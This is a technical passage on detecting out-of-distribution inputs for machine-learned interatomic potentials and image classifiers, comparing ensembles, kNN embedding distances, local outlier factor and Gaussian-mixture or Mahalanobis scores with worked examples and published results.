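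Perez and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) that misspecification is now the main source of uncertainty for many potentials, because DFT labels contain little noise and training sets are large. Standard Bayesian methods ignore misspecification. They estimate which parameter values are plausible given the data, and with enough data only a narrow range around the best overall fit remains.

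Their alternative also produces an ensemble, but its members vary for a different reason. For each training example, the method finds the parameters that fit that example exactly while worsening the overall fit as little as possible. If no single set of parameters fits every example, these solutions differ, and the size of the differences indicates how far the potential is from fitting all the examples at once. The final ensemble consists of 500 potentials drawn from the range these solutions cover.

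Perez and colleagues tested the method on tungsten with SNAP, a small potential that computes energies from a fixed set of descriptors and is much simpler than a neural network. None of the test properties were in the training data. For five arrangements of an extra atom in the crystal, the best-fitting potential had errors in formation energy between 0.6 and 1.0 eV. The standard deviation of the ensemble was between 0.75 and 0.85 eV, and the range of its predictions contained the DFT value every time. For surfaces, the spread was about four times larger than the errors, which is safe for a bound but would cause many false alarms in a detector.

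The evidence for neural networks is more limited. Perez and colleagues added a linear correction to MACE-MPA-0, a general-purpose potential covering most of the periodic table, and applied their method to the correction. They fitted the correction to half of a large collection of DFT energies. On the other half, the ensemble's range missed the true energy in about 1% of cases, but MACE-MPA-0 had been trained on that collection, so the test used familiar data. They also did not run an ordinary ensemble on the tungsten defects, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

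Results for silicon show that changing the uncertainty method may not be enough to produce intervals that contain the true value. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) compares several methods, including that of Perez and colleagues, on potentials that are linear in their descriptors. The predicted energies of three arrangements of an extra silicon atom were all too low, and the true values fell outside the 95% interval under every method. The average error for such defects was close to zero in structures from hot simulations but grew as the temperature fell. The fully relaxed defects lay beyond the training data, in a direction where the potential's errors all had the same sign.

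## Distance to the nearest training examples

Ensemble disagreement is low when all the networks make the same mistake, as in the earlier linear example. A distance score compares the input with the training data instead of using the predictions. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance compares their embeddings from a single trained network, so it doesn't need an ensemble.

### Computing the score

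To prepare the detector, the user runs all N training examples through the trained network and stores their embeddings. To score a new input, the program computes its embedding z, measures the distance from z to every stored embedding, and returns the k-th smallest distance, r_k. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Users often set the threshold τ so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs score below it.

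Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this method on image classifiers. They tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and k = 1,000 for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). A single stray training example makes everything around it look familiar if k is 1. If k exceeds the size of a small group of examples, the k-th neighbour lies outside the group, so new members of the group look novel. On ImageNet, averaging the k smallest distances worked about as well as taking the k-th.

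### Distance as an estimate of density

Suppose the N training embeddings are independent draws from a density p in d dimensions. A ball of radius r around z has volume V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 in one dimension, π in two, 4π/3 in three). If p is roughly constant inside the ball, each training point falls in it with probability p(z) V r^d, so the expected number of points inside is N p(z) V r^d. The ball of radius r_k contains k points. Setting the expected number equal to k gives

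p(z) ≈ k / (N V r_k^d),

and taking minus the logarithm gives

−log p(z) ≈ d log r_k + log(N V / k).

The last term is the same for every input, and the first grows with r_k. Ranking inputs from largest to smallest kNN distance is therefore the same as ranking them from lowest to highest estimated density, so both give the same AUROC.

The derivation assumes that the density is nearly constant within a small ball, but it makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. If the training points form a ring of radius 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them has its highest density at the empty centre, even though the kNN distance there is 1. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on an image classifier's embeddings and found that the embeddings of each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

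Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on the estimated density, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar inputs are scarce. Real shifts seldom meet this condition. For example, the embeddings of a hotter crystal probably lie close to those of the cooler one. The theorem therefore makes the distance a sensible default but guarantees little about any particular shift.

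### Dense and sparse groups

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers. Five training points form a tight group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three form a loose group at 5, 7 and 9. With k = 2, a test point at 0.8 scores 0.5, its distance to the second-nearest training point, 0.3. A test point at 6 scores 1, because 5 and 7 are both 1 away. The point at 6 therefore looks more novel, even though it lies inside the loose group and the point at 0.8 lies outside the tight group by that group's full width.

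The density formula gives 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.125 at 6. The estimate at 0.8 is probably too high, because the ball around 0.8 reaches into the edge of the tight group, where the density is far from constant. But the true density in the loose group is low, so a more accurate estimate would not make 6 look more familiar.

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. For each training point o, let r_k(o) be the distance to its own k-th nearest training point. The reachability distance from x to o is the actual distance or r_k(o), whichever is larger. Let A(x) be the average reachability distance from x to its k nearest training points. Then

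LOF(x) = A(x) × (average of 1/A(o) over those k points).

A value near 1 means that x has surroundings about as dense as those of its neighbours.

For the point at 0.8, the neighbours are at 0.4 and 0.3, and the reachability distances are 0.4 and 0.5, so A(0.8) = 0.45. Both neighbours have A = 0.15, which gives a LOF of 3. For the point at 6, the neighbours at 5 and 7 are only 1 away, but their own second-nearest training points are 4 and 2 away. The reachability distances are therefore 4 and 2, so A(6) = 3. With A(5) = 3 and A(7) = 4, the LOF is 3 × (1/3 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.88. The point at 0.8 now correctly scores higher than the point at 6.

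| Test point | kNN distance, k = 2 | LOF, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 4 | 1.17 |

However, in the other two rows of the table, the correction gives a higher LOF to a point at 0.5, barely outside the tight group, than to one at 11, well beyond the loose group. If the tight group is tight only because its points came from one short simulation, the higher score at 0.5 is a false alarm.

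In published tests on classifiers, LOF did worse than the plain distance. Sun and colleagues tested both on the same CIFAR-10 embeddings, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The kNN detector also accepted 11% of OOD images, and the LOF detector accepted 40%. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained a network on coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds. With thresholds set the same way, their kNN detector accepted 44% of other recordings and their LOF detector accepted 71%. They used k = 100 for the distance and k = 20 for LOF, so the choice of k may explain part of the gap. The classes in these datasets may also be about equally dense, which would leave LOF little to correct.

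Atomic data are less evenly distributed, because a training set may contain thousands of ordinary crystal atoms for each atom at a defect. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) adjusts for local density more simply. It sorts the training atoms of each element into clusters and measures a new atom's distance from the nearest cluster, scaled by that cluster's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The atom's grade is this distance divided by a threshold calculated from the cluster's own training atoms. A grade above 1 means that the atom is unusual for its cluster, and 2 to 5% of the training atoms exceed 1.

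### Descriptors, embeddings and metrics

The stored vectors can also be fixed descriptors, which are numbers computed from a structure by a set formula, instead of coming from a network. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) compared the two options on transition-metal complexes, molecules in which groups of atoms surround a central metal atom. They trained a network on 1,901 complexes to predict the energy difference between two spin states, then tested it on 116 complexes chosen from an experimental database to be unlike the training set. The average error was 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data and 8.6 kcal/mol on the test complexes.

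Janet and colleagues then rejected the complexes furthest from the training data and measured the error on the rest. The average error never fell below 5 kcal/mol when they measured distances between lists of 155 fixed descriptors, however many complexes they rejected. It fell to 3 kcal/mol on the closest 30 or so complexes when they used embeddings from the last hidden layer instead. Their explanation is that training shrinks the differences that don't affect the prediction, so irrelevant descriptors no longer distort the distance.

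The same shrinkage can be a disadvantage for detecting novelty. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (2023) compares scores for networks that predict solubility. A density score based on fixed molecular fingerprints had a correlation of 0.965 with novelty, against 0.500 for the same type of score based on learned embeddings. Both scores predicted errors poorly, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.18, though the embedding score did slightly better. If the embedding has lost a difference between inputs, changing k can't recover it. For some networks that predict crystal properties, the kNN score is close to chance.

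Distances between embeddings are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a developer multiplies one entry of every embedding by 10 and divides the corresponding weights in the final layer by 10. The network's predictions stay the same, but that entry now counts 100 times as much in the squared distance, so a different training example may become the nearest. Rescaling each entry to unit variance removes this dependence on scale, though variation shared by strongly correlated entries is still counted once for each entry.

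Another option is to normalise each embedding, dividing it by its length so that only its direction matters. On ImageNet, this lowered the share of OOD images that Sun and colleagues' detector accepted from almost 100% to 38%. Normalisation helps because familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, and at a given angle, longer vectors are farther apart. For example, suppose a familiar image and its nearest training image both have embeddings of length 10, separated by 60°. The distance between them is 10. A novel image with an embedding of length 2, at 90° to its nearest training embedding of length 10, is 10.2 away, which is almost the same. After normalisation, the distances are 1 for the familiar image and 1.41 for the novel one.

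For atoms, a vector's length can carry essential information. Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe each atom's surroundings with 7,194 numbers from inside the network and compress them to 128 with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances. When a crystal is stretched until an atom's neighbours are out of range, all these numbers shrink towards zero. Zero lay within the broad spread of the training data, so the detector accepted stretched crystals in all six structures they tested. After they normalised the vectors and added the logarithms of the original lengths as extra entries, the detector flagged both stretched and compressed crystals.

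Distances measured in the last hidden layer worked less well for these potentials. The layer's 65 activations are computed from 17 numbers, whereas the arrangement of seven neighbours around an atom has 18 degrees of freedom. Different surroundings can therefore have the same embedding, which puts them at distance zero from each other. On structures from a different dataset, the Spearman correlation between the distance and the force error was 0.47 with the last hidden layer and 0.54 with the normalised vectors.

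### Scoring atoms or whole structures

A structure's distance to the training data can be computed in two ways. The first is to average the embeddings of its atoms and compare that average with the averages for the training structures. The second is to find the distance from each atom to its nearest training atom and then combine these distances. The first method can miss unfamiliar atoms because their embeddings can cancel out in the average. For example, a structure whose two atoms have embeddings of −1 and 1 has the same average as a training structure whose two atoms both have embeddings of 0, even if no training atom has an embedding near −1 or 1.

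*Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (Musielewicz, Lan and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on simulated catalysts, in which a small molecule sits on a metal surface. Its main potential, EquiformerV2, is equivariant, meaning that part of each atom's embedding rotates with the structure. Two copies of the same structure in different orientations can therefore have embeddings that are far apart. The rest of the embedding is invariant, meaning that rotation doesn't change it.

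They stored the embeddings of 460,000 training structures and used the distance to the nearest one (k = 1). They used 25,000 familiar structures to convert distances into predicted errors, then tested these predictions on about 25,000 OOD structures. They grouped the OOD structures into 20 bins by predicted error and calculated R², which is 1 if the typical error in each bin matches the prediction and can be negative if the match is poor.

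| Embedding | Averaged over atoms first | Mean of per-atom distances |
|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2, complete | −14.71 | 0.81 |
| EquiformerV2, invariant part | −0.63 | 0.87 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.82 | 0.93 |

GemNet-OC is an older and less accurate potential than EquiformerV2, and its embeddings are fully invariant. Distances between those embeddings nevertheless predicted EquiformerV2's errors best, with an R² of 0.95 when Musielewicz and colleagues summed the per-atom distances. The drawback is that a user must run both networks.

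They also tested a gradual shift by placing more and more oxygen atoms on a platinum surface, when each training structure contained only one adsorbed molecule. The predicted error increased smoothly with each added atom, and the actual error followed the same general trend. Ensembles did not show this steady growth on strongly deformed carbon crystals.

### High dimensions and the convex hull

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If the entries of a d-dimensional embedding were independent and followed the same bell curve, the distances between random pairs would have a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d) of their average. This is roughly 50% in two dimensions, 6% in 128, and under 2% in the 2,048 dimensions of Sun and colleagues' ImageNet embeddings. The nearest training example would then be hardly closer than a typical one. Janet and colleagues acknowledge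 that Euclidean distance can be an ambiguous measure of similarity in high-dimensional spaces.

Real embeddings are less affected because their entries are correlated, and the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions of this surface, d, is called the intrinsic dimension, and we can estimate it from ratios of distances to neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is locally constant, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is therefore x^(−d), and the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

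Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) used this estimate in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, a study of what extrapolation means for potentials. Under a common definition, a prediction is an extrapolation if its input lies outside the convex hull of the training set, and an interpolation otherwise. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of training points, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

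They checked whether test atoms lay inside the hull for three datasets. The first had liquid water for training and 54 phases of ice for testing. The second had six elements, with the training and test structures split at random, and the third had a cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures. When they described each atom by only the two directions in which the data varied most, all test atoms were inside the hull. With 10 to 20 directions, almost none were, even for the random split, where the test structures were in-distribution.

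This happens because every added dimension gives a new point another way to be slightly more extreme than the training points. The potentials needed these extra dimensions to reach their best accuracy, so they were making good predictions outside the hull. Lying outside the hull is therefore not a useful warning sign, because almost every input does. A two-dimensional plot in which the training data appear to cover the test data is not good evidence that predictions will be reliable either.

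As an alternative, Zeni and colleagues estimate the density of training points around each test atom, using

p(z) ≈ (k − 1) / (N V r_k^d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension. They choose k separately for each atom, increasing it until the density around the next neighbour differs too much from the density around the atom itself. This keeps the ball small where the density changes quickly and makes it larger where the density is even. Because k now varies, ranking by density is no longer exactly the same as ranking by r_k.

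For all the elements and for the gold clusters, the average force error rose as the estimated density fell. In the gold tests, each potential was trained at one temperature and tested at the other four. The averages are over groups of atoms with similar densities, so they don't show how much the errors varied within a group. The potentials were linear models with fixed descriptors, and the relation between density and error depended on the material and the descriptors.

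### Duplicates and storage

Successive frames of a simulation are nearly identical, so a threshold set using randomly held-out frames can be too low. If a developer saves frames very frequently and holds out a random 10% of them, almost every held-out frame has a near-copy in the training set. The held-out distances are then tiny, and so is the threshold. A second simulation under the same conditions has no near-copies in the training set, so many of its frames may be flagged even though they are in-distribution. Holding out entire simulations avoids this problem. Zeni and colleagues spaced their gold-cluster frames three picoseconds apart to keep them from being correlated.

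Duplicates also change the meaning of k. If each structure appears in 50 almost identical copies, the distance to the 50th neighbour gives little more information than the distance to the first. Exact repeats can occur even without a simulation, since an atom deep inside a slab may have the same surroundings as one in a perfect crystal. For copper, nickel, silicon and germanium, Zeni and colleagues found that 6 to 18% of the distances they compared between test and training atoms in the randomly split data were practically zero. Most of the few test atoms inside the convex hull were repeats of this kind.

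Storage grows in proportion to the training set. A set of 100,000 structures with 100 atoms each has ten million atomic embeddings, which take up about 5 GB at 128 entries per embedding and four bytes per entry. An exact search for one new atom requires more than a billion subtractions, and a simulation of 1,000 atoms would need a search for every atom at every step. Approximate search methods reduce the work by examining only part of the stored data.

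Another solution is to keep a random sample of the training embeddings and reduce k in proportion, since the density formula implies that r_k stays about the same if k/N does. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and lowered k from 1,000 to 10. The share of OOD images accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds.

Random sampling is fairly safe for ImageNet because each class has about the same number of images. But in atomic data, a type of environment may occur only 50 times among millions of atoms, and a 1% sample would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. The detector would then treat a familiar environment as novel. Lysogorskiy and colleagues instead store the mean and spread of each cluster, so storage depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of training atoms. In molecular dynamics, their score adds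 only a few per cent to the computing time.

### Results on images and atoms

In 2022, Sun and colleagues published the results that made kNN distance popular for image classifiers. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian fitted to each class. The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of images in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

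| Training data and method | Fitted Gaussians | kNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 87.4 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 63.2 | 38.5 |

The averages combine very different results for different types of image. With ordinary ImageNet training, the kNN detector accepted only 11% of close-up textures but 78% of photographs of places. Its average AUROC was 0.844, slightly below the 0.862 of a simpler score calculated from the classifier's outputs. The kNN detector clearly outperformed other methods on ImageNet only with contrastive training, so much of its advantage comes from the embedding.

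For potentials, distance has mainly been compared with ensembles, and the results depend on the measure. Janet and colleagues converted distances into standard deviations and found that 77% of the errors on the unfamiliar complexes fell within one standard deviation, against 44% for an ensemble of ten networks. But they had fitted the conversion to about 20 of the test complexes and had not adjusted the ensemble's spread in this way. The distance and the spread were about equally correlated with the error.

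A second experiment by Janet and colleagues does not depend on the conversion. They trained a model on 5% of a collection of small organic molecules, then accepted as many of the others as possible while keeping the average error at 3.5 kcal/mol. They could accept over 4,200 molecules using the distance score but only 74 using the ensemble. The 4,200 molecules are about 3% of the test set, so this advantage applies to users who want only the safest few predictions.

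Musielewicz and colleagues found that distance was the best-calibrated method on their out-of-distribution catalysts. However, an ensemble of ten networks trained on different samples of the data ranked structures by error more accurately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59 against 0.47 for distance.

The gap was wider in the 2026 tests of Lysogorskiy and colleagues, who used their cluster distance instead of a kNN search. They trained three networks on 30,000 structures and compared how well each score ranked individual atoms by force error. On held-out structures from the same dataset, the correlation was 0.38 for the distance and 0.72 for the ensemble. On a different dataset, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.85. Averaging each atom's distance score with those of its neighbours raised the distance correlations to 0.50 and 0.62, probably because the force on an atom also depends on its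 neighbours' surroundings.

Embeddings may contain more information about errors than the distances between them capture. Mehdi and colleagues trained a reliability classifier on the embeddings of an already trained potential, with labels that recorded whether each prediction's error was above or below the median. On new molecules, the classifier was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "reliable" and 57.6% for a threshold on the spread of four networks. A Euclidean distance weights every direction in the embedding equally, whereas a classifier can learn which directions are associated with large errors. The classifier needs reference energies to learn this and, like any trained detector, may miss new kinds of input.

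## Likelihood under a Gaussian mixture

A kNN detector stores the training embeddings and searches them for each new input. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) instead describes their density as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, so the program only has to store each cluster's centre, shape and weight. The score is minus the logarithm of the density at the new embedding. However, the method assumes a shape for the data, and this assumption causes several of its failures.

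### The density and the score

A mixture of M Gaussians has the density

p(z) = Σ_m w_m N(z | μ_m, C_m),

where z is an embedding with D entries and the weights w_m add up to one. Each component N is a Gaussian with mean μ_m and covariance matrix C_m, which holds the variance of every entry and the covariance of every pair of entries:

N(z | μ, C) = exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)) / √((2π)^D |C|).

The determinant |C| is larger for broader components. The detector score is the negative log-likelihood, NLL(z) = −log p(z). With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density.

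Zhu and colleagues describe the method for interatomic potentials. They train one network, run the training structures through it, and record the rotation-invariant part of each atom's embedding from just before the energy output. They then fit a single mixture to the embeddings of all the atoms. For a new structure, they run the network once and use the mixture to compute a negative log-likelihood (NLL) for each atom. Their larger training set had 100 structures of a 27-atom molecule, so they fitted the mixture to at most 2,700 embeddings, each with 8 or 16 entries. In their tests, the NLL was about as informative as the spread of ten networks' predictions.

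### Two clusters and the gap between them

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with half of the training data around 0, half around 10, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, of which 1 comes from the spread within the groups and 25 from the distance between the groups and the overall mean. The table compares the NLL of this Gaussian with that of a mixture with one component per group.

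| Embedding | Single Gaussian | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.03 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 13.42 |
| 13 | 3.78 | 6.11 |

The single Gaussian has its highest density at the midpoint, 5, although almost no training data lie there. Under the mixture, the density at 5 is about 130,000 times lower than at 0. If the two groups were atoms in two crystal phases, an atom partway through a transition might well have an embedding in the gap, and only the mixture would flag it.

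The same thing can happen in a mixture with too few components, because one component then has to cover two groups and the gap between them.

### Fitting the mixture

Zhu and colleagues choose the starting means with k-means clustering. This algorithm picks M centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

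Expectation-maximisation (EM) then improves the fit by alternating between two steps. The expectation step keeps the components fixed and computes the probability that component m produced embedding z_i:

r_im = w_m N(z_i | μ_m, C_m) / p(z_i).

The maximisation step keeps these probabilities fixed and treats them as fractional memberships. If N_m = Σ_i r_im is the total membership of component m and N is the number of embeddings, the new parameters are

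w_m = N_m / N,

μ_m = (1/N_m) Σ_i r_im z_i,

C_m = (1/N_m) Σ_i r_im (z_i − μ_m)(z_i − μ_m)ᵀ.

An embedding at 4 lies between two equally weighted components centred at 0 and 10. If both components have a standard deviation of 5 early in the fitting, the embedding belongs 60% to the first and 40% to the second, so it affects both means. Once the standard deviations have shrunk to 1, it belongs 99.995% to the first.

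EM never lowers the likelihood of the training data, so it converges. It may reach only a local maximum, so different starting points can produce different mixtures.

The user also chooses how much the components can vary in shape. A full covariance matrix lets a component stretch in any direction, a diagonal one ignores correlations between entries, and a spherical one gives it the same spread in every direction. Components can also share one matrix. The table shows how many covariance parameters each option has.

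| Covariance | D = 16 | D = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Full, one per component | 136 each | 8,256 each |
| Full, shared | 136 in total | 8,256 in total |
| Diagonal | 16 each | 128 each |
| Spherical | 1 each | 1 each |

Zhu and colleagues give every component its own full covariance matrix, as do Tan and colleagues, whose embeddings have 128 entries. One of the training sets used by Tan and colleagues has 78 structures of ammonia, which gives at most 312 embeddings, one for each atom. A full covariance matrix needs at least 129 embeddings to have some spread in every direction, so two components would need at least 258 of the 312.

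### Choosing the number of components

Adding components always allows a closer fit to the training data, so likelihood alone cannot determine how many to use. Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = K ln N − 2 ln L,

where K is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the training data. The user fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. With 16 entries, each extra component adds 153 parameters: 136 for the covariance, 16 for the mean and one for the weight. For 2,700 embeddings, it must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than about 600 nats, or 0.22 per embedding.

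This penalty assumes that the embeddings are independent, but those of atoms from successive simulation frames are correlated. If every structure appears in 50 almost identical copies, adding a component raises the log-likelihood by 50 times as much, while ln N only rises from 7.9 to 11.8. The criterion will then tend to choose too many components, and some may describe a single stretch of simulation. New frames from the same conditions would fall outside them and cause false alarms.

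Tan and colleagues weigh the BIC against the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when each point is much nearer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They set the number of components by hand for each dataset and list this as a drawback, although on small molecules the number made little difference to performance. Both criteria describe how well the mixture fits familiar data, and a better fit doesn't guarantee a better ranking of OOD inputs.

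### Distance in units of spread

For a single Gaussian, the NLL is

½ d² + ½ log|C| + (D/2) log 2π, with d² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance. The other terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by NLL is the same as ranking them by d. In a mixture with well-separated components, only the nearest one contributes much, so the NLL is roughly ½ d² + ½ log|C| − log w for that component, plus a constant.

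The term ½ log|C| matters when components differ in size. If one component has a spread of 0.1 in each of 16 directions and another has a spread of 1, an atom in the broad component scores 37 nats higher than an atom at the same Mahalanobis distance in the tight one. A typical atom is about 4 spreads from its centre, but an atom in the tight component would have to be more than 9 spreads away to score as high as a typical atom in the broad one. The kNN distance has the same problem with dense and sparse groups. Lysogorskiy and colleagues avoid it by giving each cluster its own threshold.

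Along the principal axes of a component, the squared distance is a simple sum,

d² = Σ_j l_j² / λ_j,

where l_j is the displacement along axis j and λ_j is the variance of the training data along it. Suppose there are two axes, with spreads of 1 and 0.01. A step of 3 along the wide axis gives d² = 9. A step of 0.05 along the narrow axis gives d² = 25, so it looks much stranger, although it is 60 times shorter. A kNN detector with Euclidean distance would probably rank the two the other way round.

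The Mahalanobis order is better if the narrow axis reflects a real regularity in the training data that the new input breaks. Unlike the kNN order, it also doesn't depend on the scale of each entry, because rescaling an entry and refitting the same clusters shifts every NLL by the same amount.

But the fit may underestimate the spread along the narrow axis. If it estimates 0.005 instead of 0.01, the same step of 0.05 has d² = 100 instead of 25. If the data have no spread at all in some direction, the covariance matrix is singular and the distance is undefined. EM can produce a singular matrix by shrinking a component onto a single embedding, because the likelihood grows without limit as the component shrinks. Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.000001, a direction with no spread gets a spread of 0.001, so a step of 0.01 along it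 still adds 100 to d².

Estimation error also makes familiar inputs look strange. The average d² of the training data from their own fitted mean is exactly D. For new data from the same Gaussian, it is about

D × n / (n − D − 2),

where n is the number of training points in the component. With 300 atoms and 16 entries, the average is about 17 instead of 16, so the effect hardly matters. With 1,300 images and 1,024 entries, it is about 4,900 instead of 1,024. A threshold chosen on the training data themselves would then reject nearly every new familiar image.

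### One Gaussian for each class

Image classifiers come with labelled classes, so the clusters don't have to be found. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, with a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It omits the term ½ log|C| because the shared matrix makes that term the same for every class.

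They justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to the softmax function, which most classifiers use to turn their outputs into class probabilities. The logarithm of the density for class c is

−½ zᵀC⁻¹z + μ_cᵀC⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c,

plus a constant. The first part doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when we compare classes. The rest is linear in z, and linear scores are exactly what a softmax classifier computes. The argument only runs in one direction, however. Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can work well on embeddings that are not Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that the embeddings "might" be.

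The calculation also suggests why a classifier's own confidence is a poor novelty score. The term that cancels, ½ zᵀC⁻¹z, grows in every direction away from the data. An input far from all the classes can still be much closer to one than to the others, and the classifier then assigns that class a probability near 1.

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the highest class probability accepted 68% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 45%. Changing each pixel slightly to reduce the distance before scoring the image lowered the 45% to 8%. Combining distances from several layers of the network as well lowered it to under 4%. Results reported for "the Mahalanobis detector" may therefore come from versions that perform very differently.

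Atoms have no such labels apart from their chemical elements, so the groups have to be inferred when the mixture is fitted. The resulting components may not correspond to groups a chemist would recognise.

### Directions that do not matter

The squared distance sums contributions from all D directions, including those unrelated to the shift. For familiar inputs, each direction contributes 1 on average. If the embeddings are Gaussian, the sum has a standard deviation of √(2D) across familiar inputs.

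Suppose that OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by 3 standard deviations along one direction and not at all along the others. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.97. If the detector uses 128 directions, the shift raises the average squared distance from 128 to 137, but the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 16. The AUROC falls to about 0.65 because most of the variation in the score comes from directions that the shift doesn't affect.

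*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The OOD data was CIFAR-10, which is a subtle shift because both sets contain similar small photographs. The OOD images were further away than in-distribution images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, and adding these to the total obscured the difference.

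Their repair is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtract the squared distance to it:

relative distance = min_c d_c² − d_0².

Here d_c is the distance to class c and d_0 is the distance to the overall Gaussian. Along directions where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are almost the same, so their contributions to the two distances cancel. Where the classes do differ, the overall Gaussian is much wider than the class Gaussians, so subtracting d_0 removes only a little. In a simulation with a single relevant direction, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.00. The table shows some of the paper's results on real data.

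| Familiar and OOD data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Known and new genomic classes | trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Known and new user requests | pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Known and new user requests | pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |

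The relative distance helped most where the plain distance was poor. It was slightly worse than the plain distance in the last two rows, where the network had been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many irrelevant features, which would leave little to subtract. On the genomic data, though, the relative distance still helped a fine-tuned network, raising its score from 0.559 to 0.720.

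Using a more flexible density does not replace the subtraction. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, networks that can represent much more complicated densities. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.761 without the subtraction, only slightly better than the plain Gaussian version, and 0.783 with it.

The subtraction cancels any deviation along a direction in which all classes are alike. If an input lies 10 standard deviations away along such a direction, its distances from every class and from the overall Gaussian all grow by 100, so the relative distance doesn't change. The method therefore suits new classes that resemble the old ones, but may miss a shift that moves all inputs the same way.

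*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically. On four subtle shifts, this raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80. The adjustment also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that the two methods don't correct exactly the same problem.

### Heavy tails and the length of embeddings

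A Gaussian has very thin tails. In one dimension, fewer than one value in a million should lie more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. If the embeddings of familiar inputs have heavier tails, some of them get very high scores, and the threshold has to be looser to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked the assumptions behind the shared-covariance detector on ImageNet classifiers. In most of the models they examined in detail, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The classes also differed in spread, so the shared covariance matrix fitted many of them badly.

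Sharing one variance across classes with unequal spreads can make an ordinary image score as more unusual than an outlier. If two classes of equal size have spreads of 1 and 3, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An image 3 units from the centre of the tight class is an outlier for that class, but its squared distance, scaled by the shared variance, is only 9/5 = 1.8. An image 6 units from the centre of the broad class is just 2 of that class's spreads away, yet its scaled squared distance is 36/5 = 7.2.

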